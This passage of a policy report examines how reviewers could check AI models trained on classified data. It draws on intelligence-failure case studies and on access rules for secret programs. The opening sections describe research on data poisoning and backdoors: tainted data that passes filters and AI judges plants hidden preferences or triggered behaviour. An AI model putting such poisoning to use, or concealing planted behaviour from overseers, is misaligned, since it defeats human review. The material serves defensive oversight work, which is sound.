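The effect normally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. If a program office has used a model to translate, summarise or label its reports, a reviewer can therefore ask whether the model the office is about to train has the same base. The office's records should contain the answer, because nobody could find it by reading the reports.

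Draganov and colleagues have since shown that using a different base model does not always give protection. Their training data appeared only to encourage short answers, but it made models favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. This worked even when one company's model wrote the data and another company's model was trained on it. No filter based on word counts or an AI judge removed more than 6 per cent of the tainted examples, even when the researchers told the judge exactly what to look for.

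The paper's claim that the attack survived all 11 defences is generally true, but some of them weakened it. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the effect in seven of eight cases. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, named Reagan as its favourite in 24 per cent of answers instead of 78. A classifier trained on real tainted examples stopped the attack completely for one of the four subjects, though few defenders would have such examples. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the data, but they ran no formal test with human readers.

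In the main experiments, every example was tainted. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the attack's strength depended on the share of tainted examples, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. Someone who slipped a few hundred reports into a large collection would probably gain little from this attack, but a contractor who supplied the whole dataset would be in a much better position. A reviewer therefore needs to know who, or which model, produced each large batch.

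Questioning the finished model sometimes caught attacks that reading the data had missed. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things, an AI judge detected a problem in every test of the standard attack, but it also wrongly flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of tests. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for the model as well as the data.

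### What a reviewer without the data can say

The detection rates that Egler and colleagues measured give an idea of how much a clean verdict is worth. Let p be the chance that a training run contains a planted change, d the share of such changes that a reviewer detects, and f the share of sound models that they wrongly accuse. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the model is bad anyway is

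p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that p is 2 per cent, an invented figure, and that f is 1 per cent.

| What the reviewer could use | Chance of a planted change after a clean verdict | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 1.99% | 2.8% |
| A fixed set of harmful requests only | 1.6% | 28% |
| Training data only | 1.6% | 32% |
| All the tools, including the data | 0.9% | 53% |

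If a reviewer has only questioned the model, their approval barely changes the odds that it contains a bad change. If the reviewer has used every tool, approval cuts that risk by slightly more than half. Fixed tests look about as useful as the data alone in this comparison, but only for attacks that such tests happen to expose. At a threshold that allowed no false alarms, the tests detected 0.6 per cent of attacks, while inspecting the data detected 18.1 per cent.

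A reviewer's warning is more convincing if she can support it with evidence. Suppose the machine-learning engineer from the submarine example finds a phrase that makes the model ignore its users. She can demonstrate this to anyone cleared to watch, without needing the training data. She can also confirm that the model she tested is the one going into service by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. If she has the code, she can report which filters and settings it contains.

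If the reviewer finds nothing, she can say that the model passed the tests she ran, but not that it has no backdoor. She also cannot say that the analysts labelled their photographs correctly, that the program office left out nothing important, or that an informant told the truth. She would have to take the office's word on those points, though an independent review is supposed to make that unnecessary.

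## What went wrong when too few people were cleared to check?

Two American intelligence failures from the years around the Iraq war show what can happen when people have to trust a secret program without being able to check it. In one, a single lawyer wrote the opinions that declared a surveillance program legal. In the other, analysts trusted an informant they had never met, while officials elsewhere doubted him. Neither case involved an AI model, and there is a serious argument in both that secrecy was not the main cause.

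### One lawyer for a secret program

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some telephone calls and emails without a warrant, and to collect bulk records of who had contacted whom. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally requires an order from a special court for such surveillance inside the United States. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, ran under 43 presidential authorisations until February 2007.

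Congress later ordered the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies to investigate, and they published an unclassified report in July 2009. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, quotes the New York Times' summary that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear. Much of the detail on the legal work comes from a separate volume, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the government has since partly declassified.

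The White House decided who at the Justice Department could know about the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft was briefed on it the day he first certified it. An aide, Daniel Levin, told him it wasn't fair that he was the only official in the department who knew, and advised him to ask for someone who could judge whether the program was legal. The White House allowed him one person, John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government authoritative legal advice. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that the president himself had decided to admit Yoo.

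Yoo had already written two memoranda about a "hypothetical" surveillance program. He addressed the first to a deputy White House counsel who did not have access to the real one. His first opinion on Stellar Wind is dated 2 November, four weeks after the president authorised the program. A colleague in the office would normally have checked such an opinion. Yoo wrote that it had "not undergone the usual editing and review process" because the subject was so sensitive and time so short. Jay Bybee, who became his superior that month, never gained access to the program and could not tell investigators how Yoo had come to write the opinions.

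Over the following months, a few others learned of the program, including the Justice Department's chief intelligence lawyer and the surveillance court's presiding judge. According to ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, the next presiding judge was first briefed on 17 May 2002, and Yoo answered her questions in a letter. The NSA's own inspector general did not gain access until August 2002, when the program was ten months old. The White House also kept the legal opinions from the NSA, although its staff relied on them every day.

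### What Yoo's successors found

Yoo left in May 2003, and Patrick Philbin took over his work on the program. Jack Goldsmith became head of the office later that year and joined Philbin in reassessing the opinions. They found a serious omission in Yoo's argument that Congress had never clearly tried to restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches for national security. His opinion did not mention FISA's wartime rule, which allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. By setting that limit, Congress had arguably shown that it meant the law to apply in war as well as in peace.

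A central point in Yoo's argument was that FISA would be unconstitutional if it bound the president here. Goldsmith also objected that Yoo had asserted this without analysing how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress. In March 2004 the department reached the more basic conclusion that Yoo's opinions did not cover the program. Gonzales had thought they did, because the hypothetical program in the early memoranda was broader than the real one.

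Ashcroft was by then seriously ill, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to certify the program. On 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature, and Ashcroft refused too. The next day the president renewed the program with a certification from Gonzales. It was the only one of the 43 authorisations that no senior Justice Department official had approved. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues considered resigning. Comey and Mueller each met the president, who then agreed to change the program. Goldsmith's office issued a new opinion in May, and over the next three years the government moved the program, part by part, under orders of the surveillance court.

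The lawyers who objected had no formal veto. The law did not require the Justice Department's certification, and Philbin thought it was included partly to keep the program from looking like a rogue operation. They prevailed because the president did not want to lose them, which is much less dependable than a rule that stops the work.

### Would a second lawyer have helped?

Perhaps the problem was deference rather than secrecy. Yoo wrote in a later book that he shared the administration's general constitutional philosophy, and Bybee described Yoo as "the White House's guy" on national security. Bybee might well not have stopped him. In August 2002 Bybee signed an interrogation opinion that Yoo had helped draft, which Goldsmith later also withdrew. Everyone involved was also under pressure from the fear of another attack.

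But Philbin and Goldsmith worked for the same administration, and they found the flaws once they could read the opinions. The wartime rule was in a published statute, and any lawyer who regularly used FISA could have pointed it out. Deference may well explain why Yoo made the mistake, but secrecy better explains why it lasted more than two years.

The two causes are also hard to separate, because the White House wanted the program and controlled who could examine it. The manager of a restricted special access program can be in the same position.

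Some of what the lawyers missed was public, so an outsider with no clearance could have found the missing rule if asked the legal question in general terms. Such an outsider could also find errors in some training code, but not a false report or a wrong label. The mismatch between the legal opinions and the program could also recur in model training. A reviewer may approve an accurate description of 400,000 reports, and the program office may then train on a different set. The approval is worth little unless someone confirms that the model was trained on the reports described.

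According to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009), the inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, the former CIA director George Tenet and the vice president's aide David Addington refused to be interviewed. Without their accounts, it is hard to say how much the White House kept the list of cleared people short to avoid objections rather than to protect the program from enemies.

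### A hundred reports from one man

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who falsely told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. His story became the main basis for the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had an active biological weapons program. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong about Iraq's weapons, and it published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, follows Curveball's reports from the first interviews to their withdrawal.

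The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that gathers information from people. That service distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth, because its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that judging the source was the analysts' job. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, as the DIA's director also said in the agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005).

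The reports were detailed and technically accurate, and American contractors who reproduced the design found that it worked. They also matched what analysts already believed, that Iraq had made its weapons mobile to evade inspectors. Almost all the reasons to doubt the reports lay outside their text.

| When | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American who met him once noticed a hangover and excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA operations officers and the CIA's weapons analysts |
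| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | The same people, but no analysts outside the CIA |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used | Weapons analysts, who thought the wall might be an Iraqi trick |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The CIA's weapons analysts |
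| May 2002 | The Defense HUMINT Service declared that another source on mobile laboratories was a fabricator | Recipients of the notice, if they remembered it |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official said privately that he might be a fabricator and had had a breakdown | A CIA division chief, who says he told three offices |

The division chief thought the German's remarks were "no big deal" and assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He later said he could not have imagined Curveball was "it". The analysts knew how much depended on Curveball but had not heard the German official's remarks themselves. In December 2002 one of the division's managers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and that another source supported it, questioned whether the manager knew the reporting well enough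 to judge, and won the argument.

### How one source came to look like several

Curveball's claims lost their caveats as they moved into finished assessments. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claims to "a single source" and warned that the agencies could not confirm them. By October 2001 a CIA report stated that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, said that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Of the four sources, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The Defense HUMINT Service had already declared one of those other three a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his report or attached the fabrication notice to it.

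The error spread to other subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to believe Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how many sources there are. Suppose that analysts begin with odds of 1 to 4 that the mobile factories exist, and that a report from a new, independent source is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not. After k such sources the odds are

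O = (1/4) × 3ᵏ.

One source raises the probability from 20 to 43 per cent, and four raise it to 95 per cent. Another 99 reports from the first source would leave it at 43 per cent. But an analyst could not count the sources by reading the reports, because most CIA reports did not reveal whether they came from the same source as earlier ones.

Fine-tuning would make this worse. Each word of a report adds a term to the loss, so 100 reports from Curveball would adjust a model's weights about 100 times as often as one report of similar length from somebody else. Engineers often remove duplicates before training, but their tools detect repeated wording and would miss the reports of a liar who adds new details each time.

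A reviewer could see the problem without knowing Curveball's name. A code number shared by all his reports would show how many there were, and a short note could record that no American had ever questioned him properly. Even that much is sensitive because, according to one CIA email, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him.

Withdrawing discredited reports is also difficult. By the time the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there. He could not explain the wall, and the CIA recalled his reports. But the agencies had no system for tracing which assessments had used which sources. An office that had trained models on his reports would need a similar system to know which models to retrain.

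### The analysts who knew and still believed him

The WMD Commission blamed the intelligence failure mainly on poor tradecraft (the skills of gathering and judging intelligence) rather than on secrecy. Above all, it blamed the assumption that Iraq must be hiding weapons. The best evidence for this is that the CIA's weapons analysts saw most of the warnings before the war and explained them away, so more access would not have helped them. The agencies also made mistakes where the facts were easier to share. Most concluded that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996.

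Political pressure is the other common explanation. The commission found no evidence of it, and the analysts all denied that it had changed their judgments. But the commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Analysts also told it that the approaching war had pushed them towards worst-case assumptions. Managers can also defer to their superiors without being ordered to. Some analysts said managers were slow to abandon Curveball after the invasion partly because of how it would look to the CIA's leadership and to officials in Washington.

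The commission's account also lacks key testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* notes that the commission interviewed neither Curveball nor the Germans who handled him. The handlers told the newspaper they had made clear that they could not verify his claims.

Secrecy still did some of the damage. Analysts outside the CIA never saw the messages about Curveball's behaviour. The officials who vetted Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations spent days trying to remove doubtful material. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the State Department's reviewers did not know that CIA officers were arguing about Curveball at the same time. Access to the evidence may have mattered, since Department of Energy experts who could examine the tubes' specifications dissented from the majority,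 while no agency dissented on the mobile factories. Those experts were outvoted and still thought for other reasons that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. A dissent on Curveball might not have changed the estimate either, but it would have warned the estimate's readers.

On balance, poor judgment did more harm than secrecy in the Curveball case, whereas secrecy probably did more harm in the surveillance case. The CIA analyst who defended Curveball had based her assessment on him, and the official who called the meeting regarded her as the "master" of the case. A program office will have the same problem if it lets the expert who chose a source also decide whether the source is reliable. Giving that expert access to more files won't fix this, so someone with no stake in the answer needs to see them.

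### What the commission wanted to change

The commission's chapter on Iraq called for collectors to tell analysts more about each source. The CIA had introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004, which the commission considered an improvement but not enough. It also wanted collectors and analysts to talk more, since Curveball's defenders had received the paperwork and had not changed their minds. It recommended that assessments say when they depended heavily on one source, and that agencies set up groups "licensed to be troublesome" to argue against the prevailing view.

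Some fixes were already under way. The Defense HUMINT Service had begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. An agency whose sources appeared in a national estimate now had to confirm that those sources were reliable. The CIA was working on a system to link reports, warnings and recalls across all the agencies. Each of these measures would be just as useful in a store of training data.

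The commission accepted that sharing details about sources is dangerous, and it recommended tailoring access carefully instead of opening the files. It also recognized that American rules could not fully solve the problem, because foreign services had withheld the identities of two other important sources for fear of leaks in Washington. A reviewer of a model trained on allied intelligence may find that the program office does not know the source either.

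### The cases that stay secret

Both stories are public because something went badly wrong. Newspapers exposed the surveillance program in 2005, and the invasion of Iraq revealed that the weapons did not exist. When a small compartment works well, there is usually no inquiry and nothing to publish. Most successes presumably stay secret, though a few come out decades later. Britain, for example, admitted in the 1970s that it had read German ciphers throughout much of the Second World War.

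Even information about the failures becomes public slowly and in parts. The inspectors general's full report on Stellar Wind was entirely classified in 2009. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*, the public got part of it only after the New York Times went to court. In February 2016, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) replaced one page, on Yoo's reading of FISA, with a less redacted copy.

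These cases can show how a short access list lets an error survive, but not how often it happens. They could be biased in either direction. They may make secrecy look worse than it is because the successes are missing, or better than it is because a project that nobody outside can check is less likely to discover its own mistakes. Suppose that 100 secret projects have outside reviewers and 100 do not, and that three of the reviewed projects fail and five of the others. If two-thirds of the failures come to light where there are reviewers and only a fifth where there are none, the public will hear of two failures among the reviewed projects and one among the rest, and anyone counting published failures would wrongly conclude that reviewers make failure more likely.

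## Who has a legal right to look inside a secret program?

Several American bodies can ask to see a secret program's records while it is running, including the department's own auditors, its inspector general, Congress, and Congress's audit office. Each requests access through a different process, and in each process another official can refuse or delay the request. These bodies usually review spending, legality and the protection of secrets, so a reviewer who wants to check a model's training data has to use powers that Congress and the department wrote for other purposes.

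### The need-to-know clause of 2013

The Department of Defense once had a rule that came close to giving its reviewers a right of access. *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) provided that employees with legal, fiscal, audit, investigative or oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know", so program officials could not turn an auditor away by arguing that her work did not require the information. But the same sentence allowed access only "when determined necessary by an access approval authority", so the approving official could accept that the auditor needed to know and still decide that access was unnecessary. The rule also applied only to the department's employees, which left out a professor or contractor brought in to review a training run.

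The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, which replaced that document, has no such clause. Reviewers, like everyone else, must now be nominated by someone already in the program. Under the department's accompanying directive, access "will be strictly limited to the minimum number of personnel necessary".

The new wording is slightly more favorable to reviewers in two ways. The 2013 text limited access to the number of people necessary "for execution of the program", which a manager could have read as excluding anyone who only checks the work. It also required each person to "clearly and materially contribute" to execution or oversight, whereas the directive now requires only that they contribute. Neither change entitles a reviewer to access. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 security manual, a refusal for insufficient need-to-know is final, although the nominator may send the same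 official a better justification.

### Auditors inside the system

A senior official called the oversight authority supervises each special access program (SAP). Each SAP also has at least one cognizant authority, who manages how the secrecy rules apply to a particular capability. The 2024 instruction requires both authorities to maintain a "dedicated cadre" for security, audit, compliance and cybersecurity. The auditors in these cadres have access, but they work for the officials whose programs they examine.

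Sometimes the same official both runs a secret program and oversees it, and the instruction then asks for coordination with the other oversight authorities. The under secretary for research and engineering can be in this position. Emil Michael, who holds that post, has also led much of the department's work with commercial AI suppliers. If his office ran a secret training program, it could end up overseeing its own work.

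Contract auditors are more detached from the program. An older Department of Defense regulation assigned audits of SAP contracts to a special group within the Defense Contract Audit Agency, unless the central office exempted them. The current directive still provides for such audits. These auditors can check whether a contractor really spent 6,000 hours labelling photographs, for example, but they have no reason to check whether the labels are right.

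Oversight authorities also review every SAP once a year. They ask whether the information still needs special protection, and they must ensure that the work stays within its approved scope, but a program could meet both requirements with a badly trained model.

### The inspector general and the Secretary's veto

The Defense Department's inspector general has the strongest right of access inside the executive branch. The department's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) requires that the inspector general's staff have timely access to all records that relate to their work and are available to any part of the department, "regardless of classification", and lets them take copies. No program manager may refuse them, and only the Secretary of Defense can deny access on national security grounds.

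The staff still need suitable clearances, and for a SAP they must send an access request to the department's central office. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* quotes the 2013 version of the rule as providing "expeditious and unrestricted access", which is more emphatic than the present text's "timely access". An earlier volume of the SAP security manual, quoted by the standards seller GlobalSpec, also stated that nothing in it should impair the inspector general's work, but the opening provisions of the 2025 manual omit that sentence. The omission probably matters little, because the right of access comes from the Inspector General Act, which a manual cannot override.

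The same Act gives the Secretary of Defense his veto. He may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to any of the following, if he decides that national security makes it necessary:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence matters
- other units' ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

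Almost any model trained on compartmented intelligence would fall under the second item. But if the Secretary uses the power, the inspector general must report its use to committees of Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons.

Suppose the inspector general asks for the 400,000 reports behind a fine-tuned model. The head of the military service that holds them has 15 working days to object. The inspector general then has 15 working days to submit the objection to the Secretary. If both use all their time, the Secretary receives it after six weeks, and the instruction sets no deadline for his answer. If he forbids the audit, Congress may wait another two months for his reasons. Fine-tuning a model can take a few days, and the instruction does not require the work to stop in the meantime.

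Even with full access, the inspector general can only make findings and recommendations. The president can also remove the inspector general. Robert Storch approved the 2024 instruction that November, and President Trump dismissed him and more than a dozen other inspectors general two months later. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress with reasons, but she did not order reinstatement.

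### Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the department cannot fire its staff or control their careers. GAO has a general legal right to agencies' records and can sue an agency that withholds them. But it cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO would therefore depend largely on cooperation to get the wiretap reports in the submarine example.

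SAPs have their own rule. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010), GAO staff "shall be granted SAP access" if they have the right clearance and the director of the central office agrees after consulting the chair and senior minority member of a defence or intelligence committee. The directive opened some intelligence programs to GAO even though the White House was threatening to veto a bill that would have let GAO audit such programs at Congress's request, a threat Aftergood (2010) pointed out in *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*.

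The 2024 instruction instead says that officials "may grant" access to eligible GAO staff "for specific projects". The director still consults the leaders of the defence committees, unless existing legislation has given GAO the task. The practical difference may be small, because the old rule also depended on the director's agreement. But the old wording required the department to admit a GAO analyst who had met both conditions, and the new wording doesn't. Congress could strengthen GAO's position by passing a law that orders a review of a particular training program.

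Another Department of Defense instruction makes the inspector general the department's main point of contact with GAO. The inspector general also advises on GAO's requests for records.

### What Congress itself can see

Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees an annual report describing each SAP, its main milestones and its cost. The law also requires notice to the committees and a 30-day wait before a new SAP begins. The 2024 instruction specifies this wait for new umbrellas, the broad groupings at the top of the system. When officials place new secrets within an existing SAP, the instruction requires them to notify the committees after the decision. A project to train a model on torpedo data might therefore start under an existing umbrella without separate advance notice.

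Members of the defence committees can see all the ordinary SAPs within their committee's remit. Members of the intelligence committees can see only those that the Secretary or deputy secretary has designated as intelligence programs. Each committee may normally have one professional staff member from each party with access to all of these programs, but members' personal staff get no access. The four party leaders in the two chambers can each nominate one more aide for access.

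These numbers matter when a question is technical. Suppose members of an armed services committee worry that the torpedo model has learned from one-sided sonar recordings. They can ask to see the records, but perhaps only two of their staff can help read them. If neither knows machine learning, the committee needs an outside expert, and the department decides whether to admit one.

The expert could be an engineer at the company that trained the model, who may already know about the problem. But the department's directive forbids contractors to give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the director of the central office. Officials may brief people in Congress who have the right access, but they must notify the central office. An engineer can report fraud, waste or abuse without first asking her manager, but the 2025 manual requires her to use special channels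 for SAPs, which the security director of the office that manages the program provides.

### Waived programs

Some SAPs are unacknowledged, meaning the government does not admit they exist. The Secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these if he determines that the reporting would harm national security. Section 119 still requires him to give the omitted information, and his reasons for omitting it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

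For a waived program, the 2024 instruction allows access to the chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager of each defence and intelligence committee with jurisdiction. The 2010 directive had the same list without the security manager. Any other member or aide needs approval from the Secretary or deputy secretary. Budget justifications go only to the staff directors.

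If a waived program trained a model, only a handful of people on each congressional committee could ask about it, and they would need the Secretary's or deputy's consent to bring in a machine-learning expert. A committee of senior defence officials, chaired by the deputy secretary, reviews each year whether waived programs should keep that status. The review can return a program to normal reporting, but the department makes that decision itself.

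The main American routes also differ in whether the person looking can stop the work.

| Who asks | Who can keep them out of a SAP | Power over the work |
|---|---|---|
| The department's own SAP auditors | The officials who control access | They report to officials who can stop it |
| Inspector general | The Secretary of Defense, on grounds set by law | Recommendations only |
| GAO | The department's approving officials | Recommendations only |
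| Defence committees, ordinary SAPs | The department can refuse extra staff | Congress can change the law or cut the money |
| Defence committees, waived SAPs | The Secretary or deputy can refuse anyone outside the small permitted group | The same, but few members know what to object to |

### Inspections that check the locks

Special access programs (SAPs) receive regular visits from people outside the project. The 2025 manual requires a core compliance inspection at least every two years, covering security management, personnel vetting, accountability for classified material, physical security, cybersecurity and security education. The inspectors come from the office that manages the program's special access, and they may arrive unannounced. Each facility must also inspect itself every year.

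An "unsatisfactory" rating in one of these inspections immediately shuts down work in the affected area until someone fixes the problem. An inspector could therefore halt work on a training project because a computer storing the reports was badly protected. But the manual does not assign her to check whether those reports contain planted examples or mislabelled ships.

Even an inspector general's evaluation can be limited to security. The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* reproduces a redacted evaluation from 2019, whose stated aim was to determine whether inspections were "effectively ensuring the protection and security" of contractors' facilities, information and technology. This is only one evaluation, and the inspector general is free to choose other subjects.

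The inspection system could still help a model reviewer a little. The department's central office can issue "special emphasis items", extra subjects that inspectors must examine everywhere. One item might require a complete log of who added or changed files in a training set. The log would count as security and also give a later reviewer evidence about where a suspicious batch of data came from.

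The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for checking whether weapons work. By law, the director has access to the records the office needs, and a major weapons program cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. Under the SAP directive, the director identifies which secret programs to oversee, in coordination with the central offices of two under secretaries. This oversight comes closer to reviewing the work itself than any security inspection does. But a fine-tuned language model may never count as a major weapons program, and in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its staff by about half.

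The 2024 instruction also requires the responsible service's lawyers to complete a written legal review, including a weapons review, before commanders may plan to use a secret capability. The lawyers could ask how a model chooses targets, but a planted training example that no test had revealed would not appear in their papers.

### Does any rule cover AI training data?

The department's 2024 instruction and directive on SAPs do not mention AI models or training data, so they give model reviewers no special right of access. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, requires the department to form a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the team's members still need the same approvals as anyone else to enter a compartment.

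It is not clear whether the act for fiscal 2027, or any directive from 2025 or 2026, goes further, and a rule about a particular secret program might also be secret.

Besides naming the reviewer, an effective right of access would have to cover both SAPs and sensitive compartmented information, because the Secretary of Defense controls the torpedo program while the Director of National Intelligence sets the policy for the wiretap compartment. It would also have to specify who can refuse access and how quickly they must answer. The inspector general's access rule already does much of this for records held in the department, and Congress could copy its structure. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 30 working days to be useful before a training run.

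### Britain's judges and inspectors

Britain gives one outside body much firmer access. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge whose office (IPCO) inspects how the intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use surveillance powers. People working for these bodies must give the Commissioner any documents and information he requires for his functions, and must help his inspectors, which can include giving them access to computer systems. The Act also sets up a panel of technical experts to advise him.

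The Commissioner and his fellow judges can also stop some work before it begins. A minister's interception warrant normally takes effect only if one of these judges approves it. So does a warrant for bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records about people who are mostly of no interest to the agencies.

The agencies' demand for training data has already led to a change in this part of British law. In a 2023 review of the Act, Lord Anderson, a former reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported that the agencies had complained that the rules slowed them in obtaining even widely available datasets for training machine-learning tools. In 2024, Parliament introduced a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a judge approves a category of such data, an agency can add datasets within it without returning to the judge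 each time. The Commissioner can inspect them later, so a reviewer would see some training data only after an agency had begun to use it.

Strong legal access did not guarantee that the Commissioner knew where to look. MI5, the domestic security service, stored intercepted material in a computer system without proper controls on copying and deletion. Senior staff knew of serious problems years before MI5 told the Commissioner in early 2019. Until then, the inspectors had relied on MI5's assurances; once they knew of the problems, they could examine the system. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held material unlawfully.

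### The Dutch power to order deletion

The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) covers both the civilian and the military service. Under a law that took effect in 2018, its investigators have direct access to the services' data, rather than a selection of files the service has prepared, and can demand explanations from staff. A separate board approves the use of the most intrusive surveillance powers in advance.

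The committee's complaints department can issue binding decisions. In June 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the two services to destroy five bulk datasets they had kept too long. A temporary law has since also given the committee's oversight department binding powers over certain cyber operations. The oversight department can order a service to stop an operation and delete data, and the responsible minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

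Neither kind of deletion order would by itself undo the training of a model on the deleted data.

Both European bodies have clearer rights than an American reviewer but a narrower remit, which is to examine whether agencies collect and use data lawfully. In the submarine example, IPCO could inspect the wiretap but would have no obvious reason to inspect the torpedo's test results. The Dutch committee could order the military service to delete an informant's report that it had kept beyond the legal limit. It would have no similar ground for ordering the deletion of an invented report that the service had obtained and kept lawfully.

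## Can cleared auditors judge a training run?

A reviewer with access to a secret program still needs the skill and time to judge the work, and protection from people who want it approved. American agencies already use cleared experts to check nuclear warheads, the accounts of secret contracts, and commercial AI models. These experts do a different job from a second reviewer of training data, but their experience suggests which arrangements could work and where they might fail.

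### How two weapons laboratories check each other

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design the nuclear part of American warheads. Their scientists now rely heavily on computer simulation to judge whether an ageing warhead would still work, and each laboratory reviews the other's conclusions.

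The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes the main scheme, which began in 2008. Each laboratory's director chooses questions about the warheads the laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory answers them with its own simulation software and reports directly to that director, not to the designers. Staff at both laboratories already work with weapon-design secrets, so reviewers don't need a long admission process.

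The findings also reach officials outside the laboratory. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the yearly timetable at Los Alamos. Four Livermore teams each assess one type of warhead or bomb and brief the Los Alamos director in August. A separate "red team", with members from both laboratories and from Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, also challenges the assessments. By law, the director must summarise all these reviewers' findings in a letter to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and the president forwards the letter to Congress. The director could still soften a criticism, because the letter is due by the end of September and the Livermore teams don't deliver their written reports until December.

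The National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust". In one case, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. The error was in Sandia's work on a safety signal for arming and firing a warhead. The laboratories supplied this example, so it doesn't show how often outside reviewers miss errors.

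More recent evidence is weaker. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that outside panels met in fiscal 2025 and consistently praised its research. But those panels include members of the contractor's own board and assess staff and research quality in general.

Much of the value of the mutual checks comes from the laboratories' different methods. In the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the study, told Congress that the two laboratories' models sometimes produce different results. Scientists learn from working out why. Some observers worried that the laboratories were growing too alike because staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share software.

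A second team could check a fine-tuned model in a similar way. It would start from the same 400,000 reports, apply its own filters, train its own model and compare the two models' answers. If one model calls a ship a frigate and the other calls it a destroyer, at least one is wrong. But if both teams train on the same planted reports, the models may agree and both be wrong. The comparison is better at exposing mistakes in code and data selection than at exposing false information already in the reports.

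An independent review would also take a lot of time and work. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately reassessed the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The work took years, and the laboratories later turned to smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

### Why low stakes helped

The Los Alamos and Livermore teams advise a director but can't stop work themselves, and no funding depends directly on their findings. The National Academies saw this as a strength, because scientists discuss weaknesses more openly when neither laboratory has anything to lose.

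The stakes were higher when the laboratories competed to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials from the Defense Department and the nuclear agency. The criticism improved both designs but left resentment that the committee still detected in 2015.

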